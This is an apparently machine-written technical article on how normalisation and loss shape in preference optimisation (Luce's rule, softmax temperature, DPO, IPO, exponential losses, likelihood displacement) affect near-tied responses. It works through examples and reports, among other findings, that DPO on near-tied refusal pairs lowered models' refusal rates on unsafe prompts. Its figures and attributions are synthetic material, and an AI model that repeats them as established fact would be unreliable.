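# How normalisation in preference-optimisation losses affects discrimination between similarly rewarded responses

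## How reward scores become probabilities

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. It is meant to make responses that people judge good more probable and those they judge bad less probable. Developers collect two or more responses to each prompt in a set and have people or other models judge them. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit those judgements.

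Many of these losses turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each response's score and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores for all the candidates for that prompt. This sum is the normaliser. A common complaint is that if two responses score 9.0 and 8.8, their normalised scores may be so close that training does little to separate them. This raises two separate questions, whether the normaliser causes the closeness and whether a difference of 0.2 points is worth learning, since scores contain noise. Here, near-tied responses are two responses to the same prompt whose scores differ little compared with the spread of the scores or the noise in them.

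### Preference data and reward scores

A preference dataset records the outcomes of comparisons between two responses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) represents each outcome as a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the first option won, (0, 1) if the second did, and (0.5, 0.5) if the judge had no preference. The options in that paper are short stretches of an agent's behaviour in a simulated world, but the same notation works for text. A reward dataset gives each response its own score, called a reward, which may come from a human rater, a fixed rule or a model. The difference between two rewards is the reward gap.

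Scoring many responses takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, point out that K responses need K ratings but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses need four ratings or six comparisons. Scores also show how much better one response is than another, whereas a win-or-lose label is the same for 9.0 against 8.8 as for 9.0 against 3.0. Similarly, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, note that two annotators can agree on which answer is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it, and a single comparison does not record that strength.

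A reward model is a network that learns from comparisons to output a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training method. Developers sample pairs of answers from a model, people choose between them, and training adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible under its scores. This requires a formula that converts scores into choice probabilities, and the one nearly everybody uses is much older than language models.

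### Luce's choice rule and its relatives

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice. Let T be a full set of options and S some smaller set drawn from it. The axiom requires that

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ_{k in S} p_T(k)

In words: to get the probability of choosing i from the smaller set, take the probabilities from the full set, drop the options that are no longer there, and rescale the rest so that they add up to one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the axiom holds exactly when each option has a positive number w_i, its worth, such that

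p_S(i) = w_i / Σ_{k in S} w_k

for every set S. The proof is short. Set w_i equal to any constant times p_T(i), put it into the axiom, and the constant cancels. For the same reason the worths are unique only up to a common multiplier: doubling all of them changes no probability.

With two options the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j). Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way of rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Its first users estimated the worths from observed choices. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons. The estimated worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, scaled to add up to one because only their ratios affect the probabilities. The model therefore predicts that version 2 will beat version 3 in 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.229),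 or 69 per cent, of comparisons. That is 43.7 wins out of 63, and version 2 won 46. Bradley's overall test gave no evidence against the model on these data, and he reports that it usually fits in food and consumer testing. When it fails, one of the products often has a characteristic that the others lack.

For a full ranking there is the Plackett-Luce model, which applies Luce's rule repeatedly. Choose the best response from all n, then the second best from the n − 1 that remain, and so on down:

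P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ n) = Π_i w_i / (w_i + w_{i+1} + … + w_n)

All this assumes positive worths, whereas a reward can be any number, including a negative one. The standard step is to set w_i = exp(r_i/τ), where r_i is the reward and τ is the temperature. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for exponentiating: it guarantees positive worths, and for pairs it leads straight to the logistic function. Luce's rule then becomes the softmax:

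p_i = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

A smaller temperature spreads the worths further apart, and so gives a sharper distribution.

The same formula also follows from a model of noisy judgement, which bears more directly on near-ties. Suppose a judge perceives each option's true score plus some random error, and picks whichever looks best. Louis Thurstone proposed this model in 1927 with normally distributed errors. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reviews Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley's result that if the errors follow the double exponential distribution instead, the choices obey Luce's rule exactly, with the logarithm of the worth as the score. Yellott himself proved that no other error distribution does this once the judge also faces sets of three. In this model, the temperature sets the size of the judge's errors.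 Each error has a standard deviation of about 1.28 points at τ = 1 and about 0.13 at τ = 0.1. A score gap of 0.2 is much smaller than one standard deviation in the first case and larger than one in the second.

The logistic form does not determine what the score should measure. Knox and colleagues keep that form but argue that people judging an agent's behaviour respond much more to how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones than to the sum of rewards it collected. A score based on this shortfall predicted the preferences they gathered from people better than one based on summed reward.

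### Four responses, three sets of probabilities

Suppose a prompt has four responses with rewards 9.0, 8.8, 6.0 and 3.0, so the top two are nearly tied. The simplest way to turn these rewards into probabilities is to divide each by their sum, r_i / Σ_j r_j, which uses the reward itself as the response's worth.

| Reward | Plain share | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.336 | 0.534 | 0.881 |
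| 8.8 | 0.328 | 0.438 | 0.119 |
| 6.0 | 0.224 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| 3.0 | 0.112 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Plain shares barely separate the top pair and leave a third of the probability on two clearly worse responses. The softmax at temperature 1 gives those two almost no probability but still keeps the top pair close. At temperature 0.1, it separates the top pair as well.

The two functions also differ in what they leave out of account. Add a constant c to every reward, and each exponential in the softmax picks up the factor exp(c/τ), above and below the line, where it cancels:

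exp((r_i + c)/τ) / Σ_j exp((r_j + c)/τ) = exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ)

Multiplying every reward by c leaves the plain shares unchanged, since c·r_i / Σ_j c·r_j = r_i / Σ_j r_j. Adding ten points to all four rewards changes the plain shares to 0.284, 0.281, 0.240 and 0.195 but leaves the softmax unchanged. Multiplying all four rewards by ten turns the softmax column for τ = 1 into the column for τ = 0.1. Because rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the temperature, Knox and colleagues drop the temperature from most of their formulas. A temperature can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the rewards is known. For example, τ = 1 gives a fairly sharp distribution for marks out of 100 and a very flat one for marks between 0 and 1.

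*Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) relates these properties to the average score of the chosen option. A function whose probabilities stay the same when every score is multiplied by the same number cannot guarantee an average within a fixed number of points of the best score. If the probabilities stay the same when a constant is added to every score, the function cannot guarantee an average of at least a fixed fraction of the best. In the example, a response drawn by the softmax at τ = 1 falls short of 9.0 by 0.18 points on average, and one drawn by plain shares falls short by 1.41. Multiplying the rewards by a hundred increases the shortfall for plain shares to 141 points.

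Plain shares still have uses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability during training, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Preference losses, however, normally use the softmax. It works with negative scores, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that it preserves the order of the scores at every temperature and that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

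### Where the near-equality comes from

For the top pair alone, the Bradley-Terry model with exponentiated rewards at temperature 1 gives

exp(9.0) / (exp(9.0) + exp(8.8)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.55

The middle expression is the logistic function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) at a gap of d = 0.2. Its behaviour near zero is easy to derive. The slope of σ is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), and since σ(0) = 1/2, the slope at zero is 1/4. The second derivative at zero vanishes. So for small gaps

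σ(d) ≈ 1/2 + d/4

with an error of roughly d³/48. At d = 0.2 the approximation gives 0.55, correct to within 0.0002. Every tenth of a point in the gap is worth two and a half percentage points of preference, as long as the gap stays small. With a temperature the formula becomes 1/2 + d/(4τ), and the relevant question is then whether d/τ is small. At τ = 0.1 it is 2, the approximation no longer holds, and the true value is σ(2) = 0.881.

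The 0.55 agrees with the table, where the top two responses have four-way softmax shares of 0.534 and 0.438. Dividing 0.534 by the sum of the two shares gives 0.55, as Luce's axiom requires. Rankings behave in much the same way. Under Plackett-Luce at temperature 1, the order 9.0, 8.8, 6.0, 3.0 has probability 0.479, and the order with the top two swapped has probability 0.396.

Now for the division itself. Write Z for the normaliser. The ratio between the shares of two candidates is

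p_1 / p_2 = (exp(r_1/τ) / Z) / (exp(r_2/τ) / Z) = exp((r_1 − r_2)/τ)

The sum Z cancels when one candidate's probability is divided by another's, so normalising does not change the ratio between them, whatever the other candidates are and however many there are. All three columns of the table are normalised this way, yet the ratio between the top two candidates is 1.02 with plain shares, 1.22 with the softmax at temperature 1, and 7.4 at temperature 0.1. The near-equality comes from the function applied to the rewards and from its temperature. A developer who finds the top two too close together can lower the temperature, but removing the division would not help.

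The division does remove the overall level of each prompt's scores. A second prompt, with responses at 6.0, 5.8, 3.0 and 0.0, gets the same softmax as the first, although each response scores three points lower. The probabilities still show which responses are better and by what factor, but not whether any of them is good.

The division changes the difference between two shares but not their ratio. At temperature 1, adding a fifth response with a reward of 10.0 lowers the shares of the previous top two to 0.218 and 0.178. The difference between them shrinks from about 0.10 to 0.04, while the ratio stays at 1.22. The complaint about normalisers therefore has some merit if a loss depends on the difference and the groups of candidates are large.

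Near-duplicates are a related case and a known weakness of Luce's rule. Suppose the 8.8 response is only a paraphrase of the 9.0 response. At temperature 1, adding the paraphrase lowers the 9.0 response's share from 0.950 to 0.534, even though the response itself is unchanged. A low share for a good response may therefore reflect how many similar responses the sample contains.

### Reward maximisation with a penalty

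So far the probabilities have described choices among a handful of candidates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and in preference training it does not start from nothing. It starts from the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. ("Policy" is the word from reinforcement learning for whatever rule produces the outputs, here the language model.) The standard aim is to raise the average reward and stay close to that starting point. For a fixed prompt, with π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference policy, the objective is to maximise

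Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref and is zero when the two are equal. The number β sets how strongly moving away is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and without the penalty a model tends to lose its variety and settle on a single high-reward answer. In the running example, losing that variety would raise the average reward only slightly, from 8.9 for a model that splits its output evenly between the top two responses to 9.0 for one that always gives the first. Maximising average reward alone would still favour the second model, however small the gap. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* therefore attributes the pressure towards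 collapse to the average-reward objective itself, with the KL term only counteracting it.

The best possible policy has a closed form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

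Solve for log π(y), and everything that does not depend on y collects into a constant:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

Exponentiate both sides, and choose the constant so that the total is one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Because the objective is concave in π, this solution is the maximum. It is a softmax with temperature β in which each response is weighted by its reference probability. If the reference policy produced only the four example responses, all equally often, then β = 1 would again give 0.534, 0.438, 0.027 and 0.001.

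Reference policies are not so even-handed, and for near-tied responses the starting weights can matter more than the rewards. Divide the formula for one response, a, by the formula for another, b, and Z cancels as before:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's ratio of the better response to the worse one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. For a gap of 0.2, this factor is 1.22 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.01. If the reference policy produces a response scored 8.8 five times as often as one scored 9.0, the optimal policy at β = 1 still produces it about four times as often. The better response becomes more likely than the other only when β drops below 0.124, where the factor reaches five.

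A ratio of five is modest for whole responses. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model generates in sequence. If response b has 300 tokens, each on average 10 per cent more probable than the tokens of an equally long response a, then b is about 2.6 × 10¹² times as probable as a. Even with β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.2 would not make a the more probable response. So responses with equal rewards need not be equally probable, and a model that seldom gives the slightly better of two answers may already be optimal under this objective.

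Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term is the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for a response and the reference policy's. It is defined for any model in training, optimal or not. Some papers, such as *MixDPO*, leave β out of the definition and multiply by it later. The second term is very hard to compute because Z sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The difference between two implicit rewards is called the margin.

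When training begins, the model and the reference policy are the same, so every margin is zero. At the optimum, the margin equals the reward gap, which is 0.2 for the top pair for any β. However, β determines how far the probabilities must move to reach that margin. The logarithm of the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must shift by 0.2/β, which is 0.2 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.01.

Z cancels for the same reason that adding a constant to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Developers commonly shift a reward model's outputs to average zero for each prompt, which therefore changes neither. The result also allows the margin to replace the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does in direct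 preference optimisation (DPO), the loss that Rafailov and colleagues built.

### Three meanings of "exponential"

The word "exponential" turns up in this literature for three different things, which have different consequences for near-ties.

Exponentiated rewards usually appear in a target distribution, as in the softmax and the KL-regularised optimum, where exp(r/τ) determines the probabilities the model should reach. For a given reward gap and temperature, the target ratio between two responses is fixed, and once the model reaches it, changing the ratio further cannot improve the objective.

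Exponential weights multiply terms inside a loss and so determine how much each response counts during training. NCA, one of the methods of Chen and colleagues, multiplies the term that raises each response's implicit reward by that response's softmax share, so at temperature 1 the top two responses would have weights of 0.534 and 0.438. The weight does not have to increase with the reward. In the weighted version of Gupta and colleagues' method, the exponent includes the distance between a response's score and the average score for the prompt. The average in the example is 6.7, so the extra weight is greatest for the worst response, which scores 3.0, and nearly the same for the top two, which score 2.3 and 2.1 above the average.

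The exponential loss, like DPO's logistic loss, depends only on the margin m by which the model favours the labelled winner. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference losses, including DPO, IPO and SLiC, as one family in which a convex function of the margin determines the penalty. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), while an exponential loss would be exp(−m). Neither formula includes explicit rewards, so a near-tied pair and a lopsided one are treated the same if their margins are equal. The two losses diverge on pairs that the model orders against the label. At m = −5, the slope of the logistic loss has a magnitude of 0.99, close to its limit of 1, while that of the exponential loss has a magnitude of 148. Labels on near-tied pairs are the most likely to be wrong, and under an exponential loss one such label could outweigh a hundred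 ordinary ones.

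## DPO: the same win-or-lose label for every pair

Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each training example holds a prompt, the response that won, w, and the response that lost, l. Because Rafailov and colleagues let the margin stand in for the reward gap, the model's predicted probability that w beats l is σ(m), where

m = β log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l) / π_ref(l))

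The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that prediction:

L(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m))

If a reward model scored the two responses 9.0 and 8.8, DPO uses only the fact that the first one won.

### How hard each pair pushes

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −σ(−m). The reference policy does not change during training, so the margin depends on the model's parameters only through log π(w) and log π(l), and the chain rule gives

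∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so each step favours w over l. The bracket sets the direction of the step, and the factor σ(−m), the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, sets the weight of the pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate when trained without this factor.

When training begins, every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of 1/2, whether its responses scored 9.0 and 8.8 or 9.0 and 3.0. The weight falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but it never reaches zero. The loss falls from 0.69 at a margin of zero to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. With a hard label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, however close the two scores are.

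Pairs with equal weights can still change the model by different amounts, because the bracket differs from pair to pair. If two responses share most of their text, much of the bracket cancels. How much cancels depends on the wording, not the rewards. For example, two quite different essays may score 9.0 and 8.8, while a right and a wrong answer to a sum may differ by one digit.

The weight also doesn't depend on which response the model is more likely to produce. In the earlier example of two 300-token responses, the reference policy makes the worse one about 2.6 × 10¹² times as probable. The logarithm of that ratio is 28.6, so at β = 0.1 the margin must pass 2.86 before the better response becomes more probable. By then the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05.

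In practice, the order seldom changes. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested openly available models of the time and found that most gave the preferred response the higher probability in fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. For the DPO-trained Zephyr-7B-DPO, the figure was 54 per cent after a correction for length. A perfectly optimised model would have reached 98 per cent at the median of the β values they considered. Real training runs therefore stop far short of the ever larger margins that the loss favours.

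### What repeated labels would teach

The near-equality of near-tied responses does appear in DPO if many people judge the same pair. Suppose the first response wins a fraction p of the time. The average loss is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

and its slope is σ(m) − p. The minimum is therefore at σ(m) = p, or

m = log(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.55 this gives log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2, which is the reward gap between 9.0 and 8.8 under the Bradley-Terry model at temperature 1. The response scored 9.0 would beat the one scored 3.0 in 99.75 per cent of comparisons, and the best margin for that pair is 6. With enough labels, DPO's best margin is therefore thirty times larger for the clear win than for the near tie. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that the optimal model multiplies the reference policy's ratio of winner probability to loser probability by (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β. At p = 0.55 and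 β = 0.1 the factor is 7.4, the same as for the KL-regularised optimum with a gap of 0.2.

This assumes that each pair can have the margin it needs. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where it cannot. A margin is a difference between two implicit rewards, so the margins around any three responses, A against B, B against C and C against A, must add up to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 55 to 45. The three log-odds add up to 0.6, not zero, so the margins cannot match them. By symmetry, the best DPO can do is to set all three margins to zero, which turns the three slight preferences into exact ties. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network does not remove this kind of error.

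A more common obstacle is having too few labels. With one label per pair, the observed win rate is always 1, whatever the true rate, so the formula gives an infinite margin. Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against reading one rater's vote as a unanimous preference, and note that most datasets had a single rater or published only the majority's choice. Distinguishing a true rate of 0.55 from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 labels, more than anyone collects for an ordinary pair.

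Single labels can still carry some of this information across many pairs. If the better responses in a hundred near-tied pairs share a trait and win 55 of the comparisons, then at the start of training 55 pairs push the model towards the trait and 45 push it away, each with weight 1/2. The average net push is 0.05, compared with almost 0.5 for a hundred clear wins. The labels average out in this way as long as the model learns the shared trait and does not memorise each pair. The average is noisy, though, because every push has full size and almost half go the wrong way. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) likewise describes near-tied pairs as having a low signal-to-noise ratio and gradients that pull the model in incompatible directions.

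No such averaging takes place when the labels come from a reward model and the response with the higher score always wins. A response scored 9.0 then beats one scored 8.8 every time, and DPO treats the 0.2-point difference as a certain win. The scores could correct this, and InfoNCA, a loss that includes DPO as a special case, uses them.

### Certain labels and the KL penalty

An influential early criticism of DPO is *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first posted in October 2023). It considers a pair in which one response always wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this requires an infinite reward gap. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference policy's ratio of winner to loser probability by exp(gap/β), which is then infinite for every β. The losing response therefore has probability zero, however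 strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

Small samples of labels often look unanimous even when opinions differ. If the true win rate is 0.8, three labels will all favour the better response about half the time. Azar and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model offers some protection because its scores stay finite in practice. DPO skips that step, so it lacks this protection.

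They trace the trouble to the quantity that DPO maximises, the log-odds of winning. A rise in the win rate from 50 to 55 per cent adds 0.2 to the log-odds, but so does a rise from 99 to 99.18 per cent. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1, and keeps the KL penalty. For labelled pairs this leads to a squared loss. Each comparison enters twice, once as a win for w with a target of 1 and once as a loss for l with a target of 0:

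½ [(m − 1)² + m²] = (m − ½)² + ¼

The constant has no effect on training. Dropping it leaves (m − ½)², which is how *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss. Training raises the margin to ½ and lowers it if it goes higher.

With IPO, the penalty has an effect again. To reach a margin of 1/2, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of exp(1/(2β)), which is 148 at β = 0.1 but only 1.6 at β = 1. Azar and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three possible answers and a uniform reference policy. The data contained one comparison of each pair, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO moved all the probability to a at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to uniform when the penalty was strong. They left tests on language models to later work.

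IPO sets the same target margin of 1/2 for a near tie, such as 9.0 against 8.8, as for a clear win, such as 9.0 against 3.0. The initial gradient is also the same. The fixed target limits how far a doubtful label can move the model, but it does not distinguish a doubtful label from a sound one. As with DPO, repeated labels separate the two cases. If a fraction p of them favour the higher-scored response, the average loss p(m − ½)² + (1 − p)(m + ½)² has its minimum at m = p − ½, which is 0.05 for the near tie and almost 0.5 for the clear win.

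With more than two candidates, IPO's target for a pair depends on what else is in the sample, because the win rate it maximises is an average over opponents. If the sample contains only the responses scored 9.0 and 8.8, the ideal margin between them is 0.05. If it also contains the responses scored 6.0 and 3.0, with all four in equal proportions, the margin shrinks to 0.028, because the top two beat the other two nearly every time, which brings their average win rates closer together. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that when there are a few competing good responses and a long tail of poor ones, sampling the good ones more often widens the gaps between them in the trained model.

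The wider gaps come with less variety, and the effect can build up when developers train in rounds, each on responses from the previous round's model. Chen, He and colleagues prove that when updates in this setting are aggressive and most samples come from the current model, the model can oscillate without settling if preferences are cyclic, or collapse onto a few responses if they are consistently ordered. They found similar behaviour when they analysed DPO. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Calandriello and colleagues on the online form of IPO, which is that minimising the IPO loss on fresh preference data amounts to finding, through self-play, a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average.

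### Other functions of the margin

DPO and IPO differ only in the function they apply to the margin. Tang and colleagues defined a family of losses that includes both, and borrowed other functions from the older literature on classification, where losses also penalise predictions that disagree with a label. The function must be decreasing at m = 0 so that training starts by increasing the margin. The table gives the slope of each loss with its sign reversed, which measures the push towards a larger margin.

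| Loss | Formula | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 148 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − ½)² | 11 | 1 | −9 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(m))² | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

(Tang and colleagues write the squared loss with a target of 1, which only changes the scale of β.)

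The logistic and exponential losses are nearly equal at a margin of +5 and differ most on pairs that the model ranks against their labels. At β = 0.1, a margin of −5 means training has shifted the log-ratio of the two responses by 50 against the label. This is an error only if the label is right, in which case it is a serious one. The Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues list for its robustness to outliers, gives almost no gradient on such a pair. Unlike the others, it is bounded and therefore not convex.

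An exponential might be expected to separate near ties more sharply, but it does the opposite. With a win rate of p, the average exponential loss is

p exp(−m) + (1 − p) exp(m)

Setting the slope to zero gives exp(2m) = p/(1 − p), so the best margin is

m = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

That is half of DPO's margin, for near ties and clear wins alike.

| True win rate | Logistic (DPO) | Exponential | Squared (IPO) |
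|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (9.0 against 8.8) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.9975 (9.0 against 3.0) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (any pair with one label) | unlimited | unlimited | 0.50 |

The margin is β times the shift in the log-ratio, so halving β exactly offsets the halved margin. An exponential loss at β = 0.05 and a logistic loss at β = 0.1 therefore have the same ideal policy. They differ during training, above all in how much weight they give badly misranked pairs.

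Tang and colleagues found a similar relation at the start of training. While margins are small, any smooth loss is approximately a linear term plus a quadratic term. The linear term raises the margin, and the quadratic term keeps the model near the reference policy. The ratio of curvature to slope at zero sets the balance between them. This ratio is 1/2 for the logistic loss, 1 for the exponential loss and 2 for the squared loss with a target of 1/2. Early in training, the choice of function therefore has much the same effect as the choice of β. As margins grow, the tails of the losses matter more. The hinge loss stops raising the margin and the squared loss starts to lower it, while the logistic and exponential losses continue to raise it.

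Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with each loss at a range of β values for 20,000 steps, and judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were about equally high. The squared loss peaked near β = 1, and most of the others peaked near β = 10. The exponential loss did slightly better than the rest, though perhaps not significantly. In a second comparison, with a different model judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again scored about the same. These scores average over all kinds of pairs, so they could hide a difference confined to near ties. Still, they give little reason to expect a new function of the margin to help much once β is tuned.

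### When the preferred response loses probability

All these losses depend only on the difference between two responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the winner by 10 and that of the loser by 30, the margin grows by 20β and the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to produce the winner. Several groups noticed this in 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and asked where the lost probability goes.

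The simplest experiment used one prompt and one-token answers. Training a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over several runs. After five training steps, "Yes" had gained the most probability. By the 25th step, the probability had shifted to other spellings of "no", so the reversal of meaning did not last. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it, so the meaning was preserved.

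The explanation lies in how a language model scores tokens. It condenses the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and its score is the inner product of the two. A softmax over all the scores gives the probabilities. A training step on a pair of one-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction W_w − W_l, the winner's vector minus the loser's. The score of any token z therefore changes in proportion to

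W_z · (W_w − W_l)

Suppose the winner's token vector is W_w = (1, 0) and the loser's is W_l = (1, −1). The component they share cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving a difference of (0, 1). Moving the hidden embedding by this difference leaves the winner's score unchanged and lowers the loser's by one unit, but it raises the score of a third token with the vector (0, 2) by two units. If that third token already has more than half the loser's probability, the sum in the softmax grows and the winner's probability falls. (Training also changes the token vectors, which works in the winner's favour.) In general, the difference between two similar answers can point in almost any direction. In Gemma-2B, Razin and colleagues found that the difference between "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it.

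For longer responses the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the winner, and H_l the same for the loser. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training raised the log-probability of the preferred responses in the lowest-scoring subsets and lowered it in the rest, always by more where the score was higher. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

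In the experiment most relevant to near ties, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to prefer refusing unsafe prompts. For each of about 430 prompts, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, which already refused most of the prompts. Both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. A reward model then picked the winner, although the two were tied on the quality that the training was meant to improve. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Test prompts showed similar drops. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the damage did not come from bias in the reward model. IPO also lowered the probability of the preferred responses, so the problem was not specific to the logistic loss.

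Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, fewer than twenty pairs. Training on these prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than the usual remedy, which adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Keeping up to 15 per cent of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more.

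Filtering the data reduced displacement but did not eliminate it. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 48.1 for Llama with all the data and by 27.7 with the filtered data. For Gemma, it fell by 59.2 and 45.7. The extra loss term made it rise for both models, but improved refusals less than filtering did. The harm seems to depend more on where the probability goes than on how much the preferred responses lose. When one response refuses and the other complies, the direction between them at least points towards refusing.

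A high CHES score means that the model represents two responses similarly, but their rewards may still differ widely. For example, two nearly identical solutions can have very different rewards because one contains a wrong digit. Two essays that take different approaches can also earn the same reward even though the model represents them very differently. Filtering pairs by reward gap would therefore remove a different set than filtering by CHES score. The two sets overlap when the responses are equally good because they say the same thing, as with a pair of refusals.

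### Keeping the pair's total probability

Later work has mostly tried to prevent displacement in the loss instead of the data. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, blame the cancelled normaliser. The term β log Z drops out of the DPO margin, so nothing in the loss keeps track of how much probability the two responses have together. They add a penalty that does:

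λ [log((q(w) + q(l)) / (q_ref(w) + q_ref(l)))]²

Here q is a response's length-corrected probability, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two responses' q values have the same sum as under the reference policy. Any probability removed from the loser must then go to the winner rather than to a third response.

Im and colleagues applied the penalty to DPO and to SimPO, a variant that drops the reference policy and compares average log-probabilities per token. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and used AlpacaEval 2 to measure how often a judge preferred the models' answers to GPT-4's, adjusting for length. They also measured how much preference training changed each model's average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

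| Model | Loss | Win rate, without → with penalty (%) | Change in knowledge and reasoning, without → with penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 21.7 → 25.0 | −3.3 → +3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 23.7 → 25.5 | −2.8 → −1.0 |
| OLMo-7B | DPO | 9.0 → 9.9 | −1.6 → +0.7 |
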